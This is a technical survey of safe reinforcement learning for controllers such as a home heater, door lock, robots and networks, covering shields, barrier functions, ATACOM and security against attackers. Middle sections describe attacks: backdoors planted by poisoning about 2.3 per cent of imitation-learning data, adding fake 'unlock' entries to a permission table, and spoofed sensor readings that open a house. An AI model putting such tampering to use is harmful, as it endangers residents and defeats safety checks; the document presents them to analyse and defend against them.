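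Suppose the heater is either off or at full power, the agent acts once a minute, and each cell covers 0.5°C. A minute of heating would raise the room from just below 23°C to 23.1°C, so the shield forbids heating in the whole cell from 22.5 to 23°C, even though heating is safe up to 22.88°C. Cells of 0.1°C would allow heating up to 22.8°C, but small cells soon become too numerous. One room needs 180 of them to cover 5 to 23°C, and four rooms need 180⁴, or about a billion.

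Coarse cells can also make a safe system appear to have no safe states. Brorholt and colleagues describe an object that circles an obstacle at a constant distance. It never hits the obstacle, but square cells cut across its path. Some point in each cell leads to a cell closer to the obstacle, so the calculation eventually removes every cell.

Changing the coordinates solves this problem. The satellite's distance from the centre never changes, so if the cells divide angle and distance, no safe cell leads to an unsafe one. In a larger version with several obstacles, where the satellite can steer, the new coordinates reduced the grid from 176,400 cells to 27,300 and the computing time from 161 seconds to 10.

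The improvement was greater for a bouncing ball that the agent must keep in motion by hitting it. With position and velocity as coordinates, the calculation required 520,000 cells and 19 minutes. Replacing position with mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in free flight, reduced this to 650 cells and 1.3 seconds. But energy and position together do not determine whether the ball is rising or falling, and with that pair the calculation removed every cell.

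A similar change would probably help when modeling a heater that stays hot after it switches off. The designer could replace the heater's temperature with the highest temperature the room will reach if the heater switches off now. That predicted peak stays constant while the stored heat flows into the room, as the ball's energy does in flight.

### Finding the reachable cells by simulation

The hard part is finding every cell the system could reach. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of the same name that approximates these cells with simulations. The tool picks evenly spaced points in each cell, simulates each action from them, and records where the system ends up. It can repeat the simulations if the result is partly random.

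The calculation treats any transition that does not occur in the simulations as impossible. For the bouncing ball, the tool ran one simulation from each of nine points per cell. If it tested the heater's relay the same way, a weld that happens once in a hundred uses would appear in fewer than one cell in ten. The shield would then allow heating in most cells as if the relay could not weld.

Brorholt and colleagues therefore test the finished shields statistically. None of the four systems had an unsafe run in 10,000 runs each, so the risk per run is below 0.053 per cent at 99 per cent confidence. (A table caption gives the shields as at least 99.47 per cent safe, apparently a typo for 99.947.) The shield for a boost converter, a circuit that raises voltage, took the longest to compute, at 24 minutes.

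The tool also merges neighbouring cells that allow the same actions. This shrank the ball's shield from 1.43 million cells to 2,972 regions, small enough for a cheap controller. Using energy as a coordinate reduced it further, to 79 regions.

### Learning the physics and keeping a backup ready

If nobody has a model of the room, the agent can learn one. A Gaussian process predicts how the state will change by comparing the current situation with past ones, and it also returns a standard deviation for the prediction. Let y be the list of recorded changes, k the similarity of the current situation to each recorded one, K the similarities of the recorded situations to each other, and σ² the variance of the measurement noise. Then

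mean = kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k₀ − kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k

where I is the identity matrix and k₀ is the variance before any data. With a single record and k₀ = 1, the variance is 1 − k²/(1 + σ²). It is close to the noise level if the current situation closely resembles the recorded one (k near 1), and close to 1 if there is no resemblance (k near 0).

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, combine such a model with a backup controller. The designer must supply the backup and an invariant set, a region in which the backup can keep the system forever despite disturbances. Each time the agent proposes an action, the shield does the following:

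1. It predicts the state after the agent's action, then after each of N further steps under the backup controller.
2. It draws a region around each prediction, z standard deviations wide in every direction.
3. It allows the action if all these regions lie within the safe set and the final one lies within the invariant set. Otherwise the backup acts.

z is 3.72 for a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step. Suppose the room is at 22.6°C and the agent proposes a minute of full power, which should bring it to 22.72°C. If the standard deviation is 0.1°C, the upper end of the range is 23.09°C, so the backup turns the heater off. More data might reduce the standard deviation to 0.05°C, which would lower the upper end to 22.91°C. The shield would then allow the heating, provided the room is likely enough to cool back into the invariant set.

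The guarantee adds up the risk of every step. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, a simulated run of 200 steps is safe with a probability of at least 98 per cent. For an agent that acts once a minute in a home, the guarantee falls to 86 per cent after one day and to zero after a week. Reducing the risk to 1 per cent a year requires z = 5.5, which widens the ranges by only about half, but the normal distribution must then be accurate for events with a probability of one in 50 million.

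That is doubtful because the proof assumes that the predictions follow a normal distribution closely enough to ignore any skew. Goodall and Belardinelli's tests mostly support this assumption, but in the obstacle-avoidance tasks they detected skew at every step from the twelfth to the twentieth. The skew was small, but 5,000 samples per test are too few to check events that happen once in 10,000 steps, let alone rarer ones. The formula for z also covers only one limit at one moment, so a prediction that must stay below 23°C at ten successive moments could have up to ten times the stated risk.

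The proof also assumes that the physics is smooth, that disturbances have a known maximum, and that the model's stated uncertainty is accurate. The last assumption failed early in training, and some violations occurred. By the end of training, the shielded agent had a measured safety of 100 per cent on all ten simulated tasks, compared with guaranteed minimums of 90 to 99 per cent. Two standard algorithms for constrained MDPs often earned more reward but were less safe. In one obstacle task, one of them earned a reward of 34.2, compared with the shielded agent's 22.9, but violated the safety rule in every run.

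Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, got a perfect score, but the backup controller took over at every step. The robot stayed upright, but the agent never controlled it. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to how hard it is to find a good backup controller and a large invariant set for complicated machines. Designing them also requires some knowledge of the physics that the agent is supposed to learn. For Hopper, that knowledge came from the simulator.

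*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) describes an earlier method that needs no hand-made backup. It trains a neural network to predict the future from camera images and a backup policy to minimise violations. The shield switches to the backup policy when too many simulated futures are unsafe. The method's protection is weaker because the backup policy is reliable only once trained.

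### Barrier functions

A controller that knows the physics can correct an action instead of handing control to a backup. It needs a barrier function h(s), which is positive inside the permitted region and zero at its edge. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, give the standard condition:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The system may approach the edge, but it has to slow down as it gets closer.

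For the room, h is the gap 23 − T. Take α(h) = 0.1h, so that the gap may shrink by at most 10 per cent a minute. Since dh/dt is the negative of dT/dt, the condition becomes

0.01(T − 5) − 0.3u ≥ −0.1(23 − T)

and solving for the power gives

u ≤ [ 0.01(T − 5) + 0.1(23 − T) ] / 0.3

| Room temperature | Highest permitted power |
|---|---|
| 20°C | 1.00 (no restriction) |
| 22°C | 0.90 |
| 22.5°C | 0.75 |
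| 23°C | 0.60 |
| 23.5°C | 0.45 |

If the agent requests full power at 22°C, the controller reduces it to 0.90. At the 23°C limit, the permitted power of 0.60 exactly balances the heat loss. Above the limit, the permitted power is low enough for the room to cool. If the temperature starts h₀ degrees below the limit, it is still at least h₀e^(−0.1t) degrees below after t minutes, so it never reaches the limit.

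With several limits and devices, the controller usually solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the permitted action closest to the agent's. The condition also requires at least one permitted action in every safe state. On a 30°C day, a room at 23°C warms up even with the heater off, so h is not a valid barrier function, and adjusting the heater's power cannot enforce the rule.

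### ATACOM and POLICEd RL

ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", changes the meaning of the agent's actions so that none of them leads out of the permitted region. Liu and colleagues first turn the limit into an equation by adding a slack variable μ, which is never negative:

T − 23 + μ = 0

The pairs (T, μ) that satisfy this equation form a line, called the constraint manifold. With more variables, the manifold is a curved surface. The agent may only choose directions along the manifold. AIhub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an article by ATACOM's developers, compares this to moving over a sphere, where a point stays on the surface if its velocity is always tangent to it.

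The command to the heater is the sum of three terms. One cancels any drift towards the limit that the physics causes, one pulls the state back if it has left the manifold, and one carries out the agent's choice. The slack changes more slowly as it approaches zero, which weakens the agent's influence near the limit. In the simplest case, where the agent directly sets how fast the temperature changes and the slack's speed is proportional to μ, an action keeps this fraction of its strength:

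βμ / √(1 + β²μ²)

With β = 1, that is 95 per cent at 3°C below the limit, 71 per cent at 1°C and 10 per cent at 0.1°C. The formula weakens cooling as much as heating, so a small β makes the agent sluggish. In a simulated navigation task with β = 0.3, the robot was too cautious to reach its target in time. A large β gives the agent more freedom but requires more frequent control.

In a heated room, heat loss moves the temperature away from the limit. Cancelling this drift would mean turning on the heater when the agent's action was not to heat, so Liu and colleagues adjust the drift term to cancel only drift towards the limit.

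In a simulated quadcopter task, ATACOM was safer than two versions of the barrier method and more robust to disturbances. Liu and colleagues explain that ATACOM adjusts actions gradually as the system nears the edge of the safe region, whereas the barrier method intervenes only when an action would break the condition. ATACOM also needs less computation per step, but this saved only seven minutes in five hours of training.

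*POLICEd RL* (2024) builds the correction into the policy. It surrounds the forbidden region with a buffer and forces the neural network to be a linear function plus a constant there. For the room, the buffer might run from 22.5 to 23°C. If the physics is also linear, the designer only needs to check that the chosen power is low enough for the room to cool at both ends of the buffer, because the room will then also cool everywhere in between. When the physics is not quite linear, the room must cool by an extra margin at both ends. The proof covers a single linear limit in a system without randomness.

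### What each method requires

| Method | Needed in advance | Guarantee | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield on cells | Model or simulator, suitable grid | No violations if no reachable cell is missing; otherwise statistical evidence | Up to 24 minutes beforehand in the examples, then a lookup |
| Gaussian process with backup | Backup controller, invariant set, largest disturbance | Limited risk over a fixed time, if the model's uncertainty is accurate | 0.7 to 10 seconds per decision |
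| Barrier function | Physics of the controlled part, valid barrier | No violations with exact physics and continuous control | Small optimisation at every step |
| ATACOM | Physics of the controlled part, smooth limits | As for barrier functions | Matrix calculation at every step |
| POLICEd RL | One linear limit, estimate of how far the physics departs from linear | No violations once the policy passes the check | Nothing extra after training |

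The Gaussian process times are for balancing a pole on a cart, with predictions 5 to 100 steps ahead. Checking 5,000 random futures instead took between 7 seconds and 13 minutes. Even 0.7 seconds is too slow for a real pole, since the controller in Brorholt and colleagues' version of the task acts every 0.02 seconds, but it would be fast enough for a heater.

### Delays, sensor errors and wrong models

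The barrier calculation assumes that the controller can adjust the power continuously. If it instead sets the power to 0.90 at 22°C and holds it there until the next temperature reading 15 minutes later, a delay that Ding and colleagues mention for ordinary home sensors, the room reaches 23.4°C. In this example, the rule is safe for intervals of up to ten minutes, because it lets the gap shrink by at most a tenth per minute. Replacing 0.1 with 1/15 makes 15-minute intervals safe, but the controller then starts reducing the power at 20.9°C instead of 21.7°C.

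Late commands cause a similar problem. If the heater runs at full power for five minutes after the room reaches 23°C, the temperature rises another 0.6°C. The controller can allow for a known delay by applying the rule to a predicted temperature, as IoTSafe does.

Heat stored in a radiator needs a different correction, because the power controls the radiator's temperature and affects the room only indirectly. For such systems, Liu and colleagues also restrict how fast the system may approach the safety limit. At 22°C, for instance, the room may warm by at most 0.1°C a minute. The controller must then reduce the power before the radiator becomes too hot, and the rule works only if the radiator can cool quickly enough.

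A thermometer that reads 0.5°C too low lets the room settle at about 23.45°C. Lowering the limit by the largest possible error prevents this. A shield computed on temperature cells needs the same precaution, so with cells of 0.1°C it would have to stop heating at 22.3°C instead of 22.8°C.

Errors in the model also weaken the guarantee. Liu and colleagues prove that a bounded disturbance can cause only a bounded violation. For the room, the bound is the size of the disturbance divided by the strength of the correction. If sunshine adds an unexpected 0.05°C a minute and the correction strength is 0.1 per minute, the room may exceed the limit by up to 0.5°C.

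Things that the controller cannot steer are harder to allow for. Liu and colleagues simulated a robot moving among ten circling obstacles, with 1,000 runs for each setting. The table shows how often it reached its target in time without a collision:

| Obstacles' top speed, compared with the robot's | Exact velocities | Velocities estimated from noisy positions | Obstacles treated as stationary |
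|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| Equal | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| One and a half times | 87% | 58% | 24% |

Even knowing the obstacles' exact velocities was not enough to keep the robot safe when they could outrun it or close in from several sides. AIhub's article gives the example of a group of predators that can trap their prey even if the prey avoids each predator at every step. ATACOM checks one step at a time, so it cannot rule out such traps.

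### Trials on real equipment

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulation. Both papers by Brorholt and colleagues, both papers on backup policies, and *POLICEd RL* used simulated systems. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an extension of ATACOM, used three simulated tasks.

Liu and colleagues also tested ATACOM on a real robot arm that plays air hockey. In the simulated version of the task, 21 constraints limit the joints, keep the mallet at the right height and within the table's edges, and keep the elbow and shoulder clear of the table. When the model of the arm was accurate, 0.1 per cent of training episodes included a violation, mainly because the controller acted only 50 times a second and the arm did not follow commands perfectly. Overestimating the arm's top speed led to more violations, because the arm could not carry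 out the controller's corrections. Underestimating it was generally safer but made the shots weaker.

The policy scored with 87 per cent of its shots in simulation and 12 per cent on the real table. Liu and colleagues then trained it on the real table for 3,000 episodes, which took about 24 hours. Its success rate rose to 71 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a conventional planning program, and the largest constraint violation in the regular evaluations was close to zero. The difference between simulation and reality lowered the scoring rate without compromising safety, probably because the constraints concern the arm, whose mechanics engineers know well, while scoring also depends on how the puck slides.

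In a more recent trial, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) ran the method from *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* on a 5G mobile network testbed with four base stations. The method learns which settings, such as the allocation of processors and bandwidth, keep the network within its specification, which might include a maximum processing delay. At first it only observes the network and uses a Gaussian process to identify an initial set of safe settings. It then changes settings where the model is uncertain and gradually expands the set.

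Engineers supply a graph of 220 variables and 367 links that shows which variables influence which others, but not how strongly. The method needed as little as a tenth of the data required by methods without the graph. Hammar and colleagues prove that the learned settings meet the specification with a chosen probability, under standard assumptions about how smoothly the network responds.

They also released one week (168 hours) of monitoring data from the testbed. A week of data from a home would cover only one season's weather. A controller that learned in January that the room always cools when the heater is off would be wrong on a 30°C day in July.

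## Attackers, false readings and security constraints

A shield can allow for random faults, such as jammed relays and lost messages, if their rate is known, but an attacker can choose when a fault happens. Suppose the home's agent sends the lock a message every minute, and the network loses one message in a thousand at random. The family goes out once a day, and the agent must then lock the door within one step. The network will lose that "lock" command about once in three years. An attacker who can block only one message a day will block that one, so the agent will break the rule every day. This attacker blocks one message in 1,440, which is fewer than the network loses by accident. An average failure rate therefore gives very little information about the harm an attacker can do.

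### From one decision-maker to two

Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic (2020), in *Secure Planning Against Stealthy Attacks via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, replace the MDP with a stochastic game, in which two players with opposite aims take turns and chance decides the rest. Each step has three parts. The controller picks a command, the attacker sees it and either passes it on or replaces it, and chance then determines the next state. The controller looks for the policy μ that does best against the most damaging attacker policy ν:

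max over μ of [ min over ν of P(task succeeds | μ, ν) ]

A shield's backward calculation changes in the same way. If b is the attacker's move, the probability of staying safe for h steps becomes

Vₕ(s) = max over a of [ min over b of Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) Vₕ₋₁(s′) ]

The minimum here covers everything the attacker can do, whereas worst-case shields for interval MDPs take a minimum only over ranges of probabilities estimated from data. The model is useful only if something limits the attacker. If the attacker can replace every command, the agent's choice of a has no effect on the next state, so no policy helps.

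Bozkurt and colleagues limit the attacker with an intrusion-detection system. It raises an alarm when two moves in a row have unexpected results, and it then detects any attack during the next two steps. Chance errors can also set off such alarms. If one move in ten goes wrong by chance, a system that reacts to two wrong moves within four steps raises its first false alarm after 47 steps on average. The controller can benefit from a false alarm, because the attacker cannot act unnoticed while the alert lasts. The controller may therefore move toward places where its moves often go wrong. Bozkurt and colleagues discourage this by discounting future rewards more heavily.

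One test of the method used a simulated robot in a 7 × 9 grid. The robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. In one task, it patrols between two points and must eventually stay inside a safe region. The short route has only one cell between the two points, and all the cells around it are safe. An attacker who replaces two commands in a row can still push the robot out of the region with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, compared with 0.01 for two accidental slips in the same direction. The controller learned to take a much longer route.

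The attacker learned to do nothing in three of the first four cells on the robot's most likely route, because an early anomaly would bring the system closer to an alarm before the attack could do any damage.

In another task, the robot must avoid a danger zone. From one cell, an attacker who replaces three commands can move the robot into the zone with probability 0.8³, or 51 per cent. The alarm goes off after the second replacement, but the attacker still replaces the third command because detection no longer matters once the robot is in the zone.

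The learning algorithm does not need the transition probabilities, but it took 512,000 training runs, which a designer would have to carry out in a simulator. The method also assumes that both players always know the robot's true position.

A robot can take a longer route to stay safe, but an agent controlling a front-door lock has no similar option. If an attacker can replace "wait" with "unlock" while the house is empty, the agent cannot prevent the break-in. The designer therefore has to restrict what the attacker can do, for example by installing a lock that refuses remote "unlock" commands when nobody is home.

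### RESTRAIN

*RESTRAIN* (Alam, Das and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of two players to a smart home. The attacker sends false events to the hub, the device that connects all the others. Suppose the owner has set a rule that unlocks the front door and opens a window at 120°F (49°C), in case of fire. An attacker can use software that imitates the thermostat to report 120°F, and the hub then unlocks the door and opens the window.

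In RESTRAIN, an attacker and a defender are both reinforcement-learning agents whose actions move the home between security states. The attacker can gather information or inject a false event, and the defender can assess the situation or block a trigger. Each agent uses a neural network to infer its opponent's latest action from earlier ones.

Let λ be the attacker's progress towards its target, from 0 to 1, and let σ = 1 − λ be the defender's tolerance. The defender's rewards are

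assess: r_a − ω log(σκ) + λσ

block: r_b − σ − log n

where r_a and r_b are the basic rewards for the two actions, κ is the number of assessments in a row, n is the number of blocks so far, and ω is a weight of 0.01. Blocking costs 0.75 when the attacker is a quarter of the way to its target, but only 0.25 when it is three quarters of the way. The term log n keeps the defender from blocking everything. With natural logarithms, the tenth block costs 2.3 more than the first.

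Alam and colleagues built their simulated home from a dataset with 12 event sources and 48 sensors, and trained the attacker and defender for 350 episodes. The defender's reward settled after about 100 episodes and the attacker's after about 150. From around episode 110, the attacker no longer got more than halfway to its target. Training took at most about 6.5 seconds per episode once it had stabilised.

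The halfway point partly reflects the reward design, because the defender is meant to start blocking aggressively when σ falls to λ, which happens at exactly one half. The reported results cover rewards, injections, blocks, progress and computing time, but not how many genuine events the defender blocked, so they do not show how well the home would still work for its residents.

The simulated attacker's reward also falls if it injects too many events, since these would expose it. A burglar who needs the door open for one minute may not care about exposure, so a defender trained against this cautious attacker may respond badly to the burglar.

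The hub checks each of the defender's actions against fixed rules before carrying it out, so the defender has a kind of shield too. Alam and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker cannot compromise the hub or the sensors that verify events, and the arrangement depends on this.

### Commands, readings, records and the stored table

Without that assumption, an attacker can bypass a table of permissions in several ways. The attacker can alter a command after the shield has approved it, or falsify a sensor reading so that the shield checks the command against the wrong state. The attacker can also tamper with the records from which a system learns its rules, or with the finished table.

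*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) reports that altering only about 2.3 per cent of the training data was enough to plant a strong backdoor in a system that learns by imitating demonstrations. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the system encounters a certain trigger.

A count table like the one Jarvis uses for homes can be even easier to corrupt. In the earlier example, unlocking the empty house fell just short of the threshold. An attacker could make it permissible by adding two more "unlock" commands, which would be 1.5 per cent of the 137 actions then in the table.

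A bad entry in a table is easier to find than a backdoor in a neural network, because a program can compare every permission in the table with the written rules. In this case, the front-door rule would remove the bad entry. The comparison also catches later changes to the stored table, as long as the attacker cannot change the written rules too.

Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani propose a design for devices that must react quickly, in which a central system sends each device a trained neural network and the rules that apply to that device. The owner then has more copies of networks and rules to protect, but a tampered copy affects only one device, and a lock with its own rules can refuse a harmful command even if an attacker controls the central system. Each device would need to verify that new rules come from the central system, for example by checking a digital signature.

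### When the shield reads a false state

A false reading can defeat a shield that contains no errors. Fahim, Oliveira and Meira-Góes (2025), in *Enhancing sensor attack detection in supervisory control systems modeled by probabilistic automata*, give the example of a self-driving car behind a car with a human driver. The controller never lets the self-driving car move closer when the distance between them is 1 unit. An attacker waits until the distance is 1 and inserts a reading of 2. The controller then lets the car move closer, as it should at a distance of 2, and the cars collide.

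A logical detector looks for readings that could not occur in normal operation. It misses this attack because the distance sometimes does grow from 1 to 2. Fahim and colleagues therefore compare how likely the readings are with and without an attack:

score = P(attack) / [ P(attack) + P(normal) ]

Here P(attack) is the probability of the events that produce these readings under the attack, and P(normal) is the probability of the same readings in normal operation. Suppose the distance stays at 2 for one step (probability 0.8) and then falls to 1 (probability 0.1). If the attacker always inserts a 2 at this point, P(attack) is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. In normal operation, the controller forbids moving closer at a distance of 1, and the distance then grows with probability 1/9. P(normal) is therefore 0.08 ÷ 9 = 0.0089, and the score is 0.9. Fahim and colleagues find that every attack of this kind that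 could cause a collision scores at least 0.9 before it is too late to stop the car.

The score ignores how rare attacks are, so it is not the probability of an attack. If one such approach in a thousand is under attack, a score of 0.9 means an attack probability of about 0.9 per cent. The detector would also react every time the distance really grew from 1 to 2, since the readings are the same as in an attack. These false alarms are tolerable if the response is to hold back for a moment, but not if it is to shut down the car.

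The home's transition graph can serve as a logical detector of false readings. In the door example, people can enter only through an unlocked door, so if the presence sensor changes from "away" to "awake" while the door is locked, the reading is wrong. But the graph can't detect an attacker who suppresses the reading that the last person has left, because the agent then sees an ordinary history in which someone is still at home. The agent therefore leaves the door unlocked.

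Training an agent to be safe does not protect it from false readings. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports that falsified observations can cause safety violations even when the attacker has no access to the controller's internals, and includes tests on a physical robot.

### Shields that doubt their sensors

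A shield can account for false readings by considering more than one possible state. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) describes a shield that keeps track of every state the system might be in and looks up which actions are safe in all of them. The shield ignores how likely each state is, so a very unlikely state can block a useful action.

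In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) use test data to estimate a range for the probability that each true state produces each reading. After every reading, their shield updates the probabilities of the possible states and allows an action only if it is safe with at least a chosen probability β, even in the worst case within those ranges.

For example, suppose the house is equally likely to be empty or occupied. The presence sensor reports "home" 90 to 95 per cent of the time when someone is there, and 5 to 10 per cent of the time when nobody is. After a "home" reading, the lowest probability that someone is there is

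0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90 per cent

With β at 95 per cent, the shield would not let the agent unlock the door. An attacker who can produce a "home" reading at will raises the upper end of the range for an empty house from 10 to 100 per cent. The lowest probability that someone is home then falls to 47 per cent, and the reading is no longer evidence that anyone is home. Ranges estimated from ordinary sensor errors do not cover this case.

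Scarbro and Mangal tested their shields with error rates drawn at random from the ranges, and with fixed rates chosen from the same ranges to cause as many failures as possible. A run counted as stuck if the shield blocked every action. The table gives results for two tasks, steering an aircraft along a taxiway and avoiding obstacles on a grid, with each shield set to minimise failures.

| Task and shield | Random errors: failed | Random errors: stuck | Worst errors: failed | Worst errors: stuck |
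|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, single estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 37.5% | 14.0% |
| Taxiing, ranges | 25.5% | 21.5% | 27.0% | 34.5% |
| Obstacles, single estimates | 16% | 52% | 12% | 56% |
| Obstacles, ranges | 6% | 80% | 8% | 78% |

The ranges reduced failures in every case, but on the grid only 14 per cent of runs were both safe and able to finish. A shield that ignored probabilities did even worse in the taxiing task, where it blocked almost every run from the start. The method with ranges was also too slow for the two larger tasks.

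The formal guarantee is weak over long runs. If the system's movements add no further risk, the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least β^H. With β at 95 per cent, this lower bound is about 36 per cent for 20 steps.

### Putting security in the reward

All these shields need a clear statement of which states or actions are insecure. Jarvis-SDN, the network controller by Mudgerikar and colleagues, deals with a problem where no such statement exists. It manages the traffic between users and a server, and every second it decides what share of each user's packets to drop. Its reward is

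R = (1 − δ)F + δD

where F measures how well the network performs, D measures security, and δ is a weight between 0 and 1.

Mudgerikar and colleagues learned D from recorded attacks. They replayed 20,177 malicious and 126,714 harmless one-minute episodes to a separate agent, which saw only the number of packets and bytes in each direction. The agent could drop from 0 to 100 per cent of the traffic, in steps of 10 percentage points. It earned a reward for each harmless byte it let through and a penalty for each malicious one. They used the agent's Q-values as D.

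They compared this learned "attack signature" with three standard classifiers. The last two columns are for unfamiliar attacks in noisy data:

| Method | Accuracy on known attacks, per second | Malicious episodes caught | Harmless episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 99.9% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 99.9% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Neural-network classifier | 97.2% | 100% | 72.8% |
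| Learned Q-values | 88.3% | 94% | 42.4% |

The decision trees caught every attack by flagging nearly everything. The Q-values were much better at recognising harmless traffic, but their false-alarm rate was still very high, at 42.4 per cent. The overall accuracy figures imply that about 44 per cent of the test episodes were malicious. If only 1 per cent were malicious, about 98 per cent of the alarms would be false.

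The controller does not have to treat each alarm as certain. It can slow down a suspicious user and wait for more evidence. In tests of the signature alone, the agent throttled both malicious and harmless traffic at first, then blocked the malicious traffic and let the harmless traffic through.

A weighted reward allows the agent to trade security for performance. Suppose that letting some traffic through improves performance by F and harms security by |D|. Looking at one step, the agent gains by allowing it whenever

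F > |D| × δ / (1 − δ)

With δ = 0.5, a breach is justified if its benefit exceeds its harm. The benefit must be more than four times the harm with δ = 0.8, and more than 99 times with δ = 0.99. For any δ below 1, a large enough benefit justifies a breach. If the transition is forbidden instead, the agent cannot choose it, however large the benefit.

Mudgerikar and colleagues tested values of δ from 0 to 0.99 in an emulated network. Higher values blocked more malicious traffic but also more harmless traffic. They suggest values above 0.8 for cautious operators and below 0.2 for adventurous ones.

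The network system does not reuse the table of permissions from Jarvis, for good reasons. A household has a fairly stable routine, but a network carries so many applications that its normal traffic is hard to define. Packet and byte counts also have far too many possible values for a table. Most importantly, an unfamiliar attack looks like ordinary traffic for much of its duration, so a ban strict enough to stop it would also stop legitimate users. Banning everything the decision tree flagged would have made the network secure but almost unusable.

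The two approaches can work together. A ban suits unauthorised changes to the network's settings, because whether a user is authorised has a definite answer. Whether a burst of traffic is an attack is often a matter of degree, so a weighted reward makes more sense in that case.

### Checking each action with a solver

Some rules are definite but too complicated for a table. Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee (2021), in *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, write such rules as logical constraints and check each action with a solver, a program that determines whether any solution meets all the constraints. At each step:

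1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The solver checks whether there is a way to carry it out without breaking a constraint.
3. If there is none, the agent receives a penalty and proposes another action. Nothing happens in the real system.
4. If there is one, the system carries out the action.
5. A further check compares the results with constraints that depend on what actually happened, and the agent receives a reward or a penalty.

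For the home with five extra devices, this would avoid storing a table of 22 million entries. The engineer would write "unlock only if someone is awake" once, and the solver would apply it in every state.

Only the check before the action can prevent harm. In the experiments, it ensured that every device had a minimum number of attack detectors and that their expected energy use stayed within a limit. The later check covered actual energy use and the losses from wiping healthy devices by mistake, and the agent received a penalty for such a loss only after it had occurred.

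Dutta and colleagues simulated networks of 100 and 200 devices. An attacker tried to spread to at least half of them, while the agent adjusted the detectors and wiped devices that seemed infected. The trained agent defeated three kinds of attacker in 99 per cent of cases. It stopped the most aggressive kind within 27 steps, while some attacks by the least skilled kind lasted up to 175 steps. The check before each action increased the agent's reward by 17 to 70 per cent. All three attackers followed strategies written by the researchers, so the 99 per cent success rate is weak evidence of how the agent would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

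*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes methods that check a trained policy before anyone uses it. For example, a solver might prove that a robot never chooses to move forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, as long as sensor noise stays within a given limit. The survey calls this the most mature class of verification tools for reinforcement learning. These checks do not cover what happens after the action, or attackers who can exceed the assumed noise limit.

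*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) derives the check from a mathematical safety proof. Its shield can adapt as the agent learns more about the system, and the state includes a budget for the remaining risk.

A check can also come too early. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that decides to restart a conveyor belt, but before the command arrives, a worker pauses the line to clear a jam. The command was safe when the program chose it but is now dangerous. An attacker who can delay messages could cause the same problem on purpose.

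D'Agati and colleagues compared checks at different points in emulated and physical test systems. A check that used a copy of the machine's state always left a gap and missed pauses that began between a few and more than 100 milliseconds after someone submitted the command. Only a check inside the controller that owns the state closed the gap.

Their most thorough version attaches a number to the state and changes it with every update. Each command carries the number that was current when the program made its decision, and the controller refuses the command if the number has since changed. This catches even a pause that has already ended, which a simple check of the current state would miss. The number should track only the facts relevant to the command. When it tracked the whole system, unrelated updates made the controller refuse valid commands, in the worst case all of them.

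### A door that must open in a fire

Checking the agent's actions cannot help if the rules together forbid every action. Suppose the home's door must unlock in a fire, but the agent may unlock it only on a resident's order. If a fire starts while everyone is asleep, no resident gives the order. The fire rule then forbids every action except "unlock", and the authorisation rule forbids "unlock".

An order of priority resolves this. The state first needs two more facts: whether no sensor, one sensor or two independent sensors report a fire, and whether a resident has asked to unlock the door. That gives 36 × 3 × 2 = 216 states. The rules, in order, are:

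1. If two sensors report a fire and someone is home, the door must be unlocked in the next state.
2. The agent may send "unlock" only if a resident has asked for it.

A program fills in the table of permissions one state at a time. It starts with all seven actions and applies the rules in order. Each rule removes the actions that break it, but the program skips any rule that would remove all the actions that are left. It then divides the probability equally among the remaining actions, as Jarvis does. With the door locked, and leaving aside all other rules, the entries are:

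| Situation | Left after rule 1 | Left after rule 2 | Entry for "unlock" | Entry for each other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fire, a resident asks | 7 | 7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| No fire, nobody asks | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| One sensor reports fire, nobody asks | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Two sensors report fire, house empty, nobody asks | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Two sensors report fire, someone home, nobody asks | 1 | 1 (rule 2 skipped) | 1 | 0 |

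The order of the rules matters only in the bottom row, which covers 12 of the 216 states. If the authorisation rule came first, the program would remove "unlock", skip the fire rule and leave the family behind a locked door.

Giving the fire rule priority makes the fire sensors a target. In Alam and colleagues' example, one false temperature reading opens the house. Under the fire rule described here, an attacker has to falsify two sensors and also make the house appear occupied. But requiring two sensors to agree makes the agent more likely to miss a real fire. If each sensor detects 95 per cent of fires and they fail independently, both sensors in a pair detect the same fire only 90 per cent of the time. With three sensors, at least two detect 99.3 per cent of fires, and the attacker still has to falsify two.

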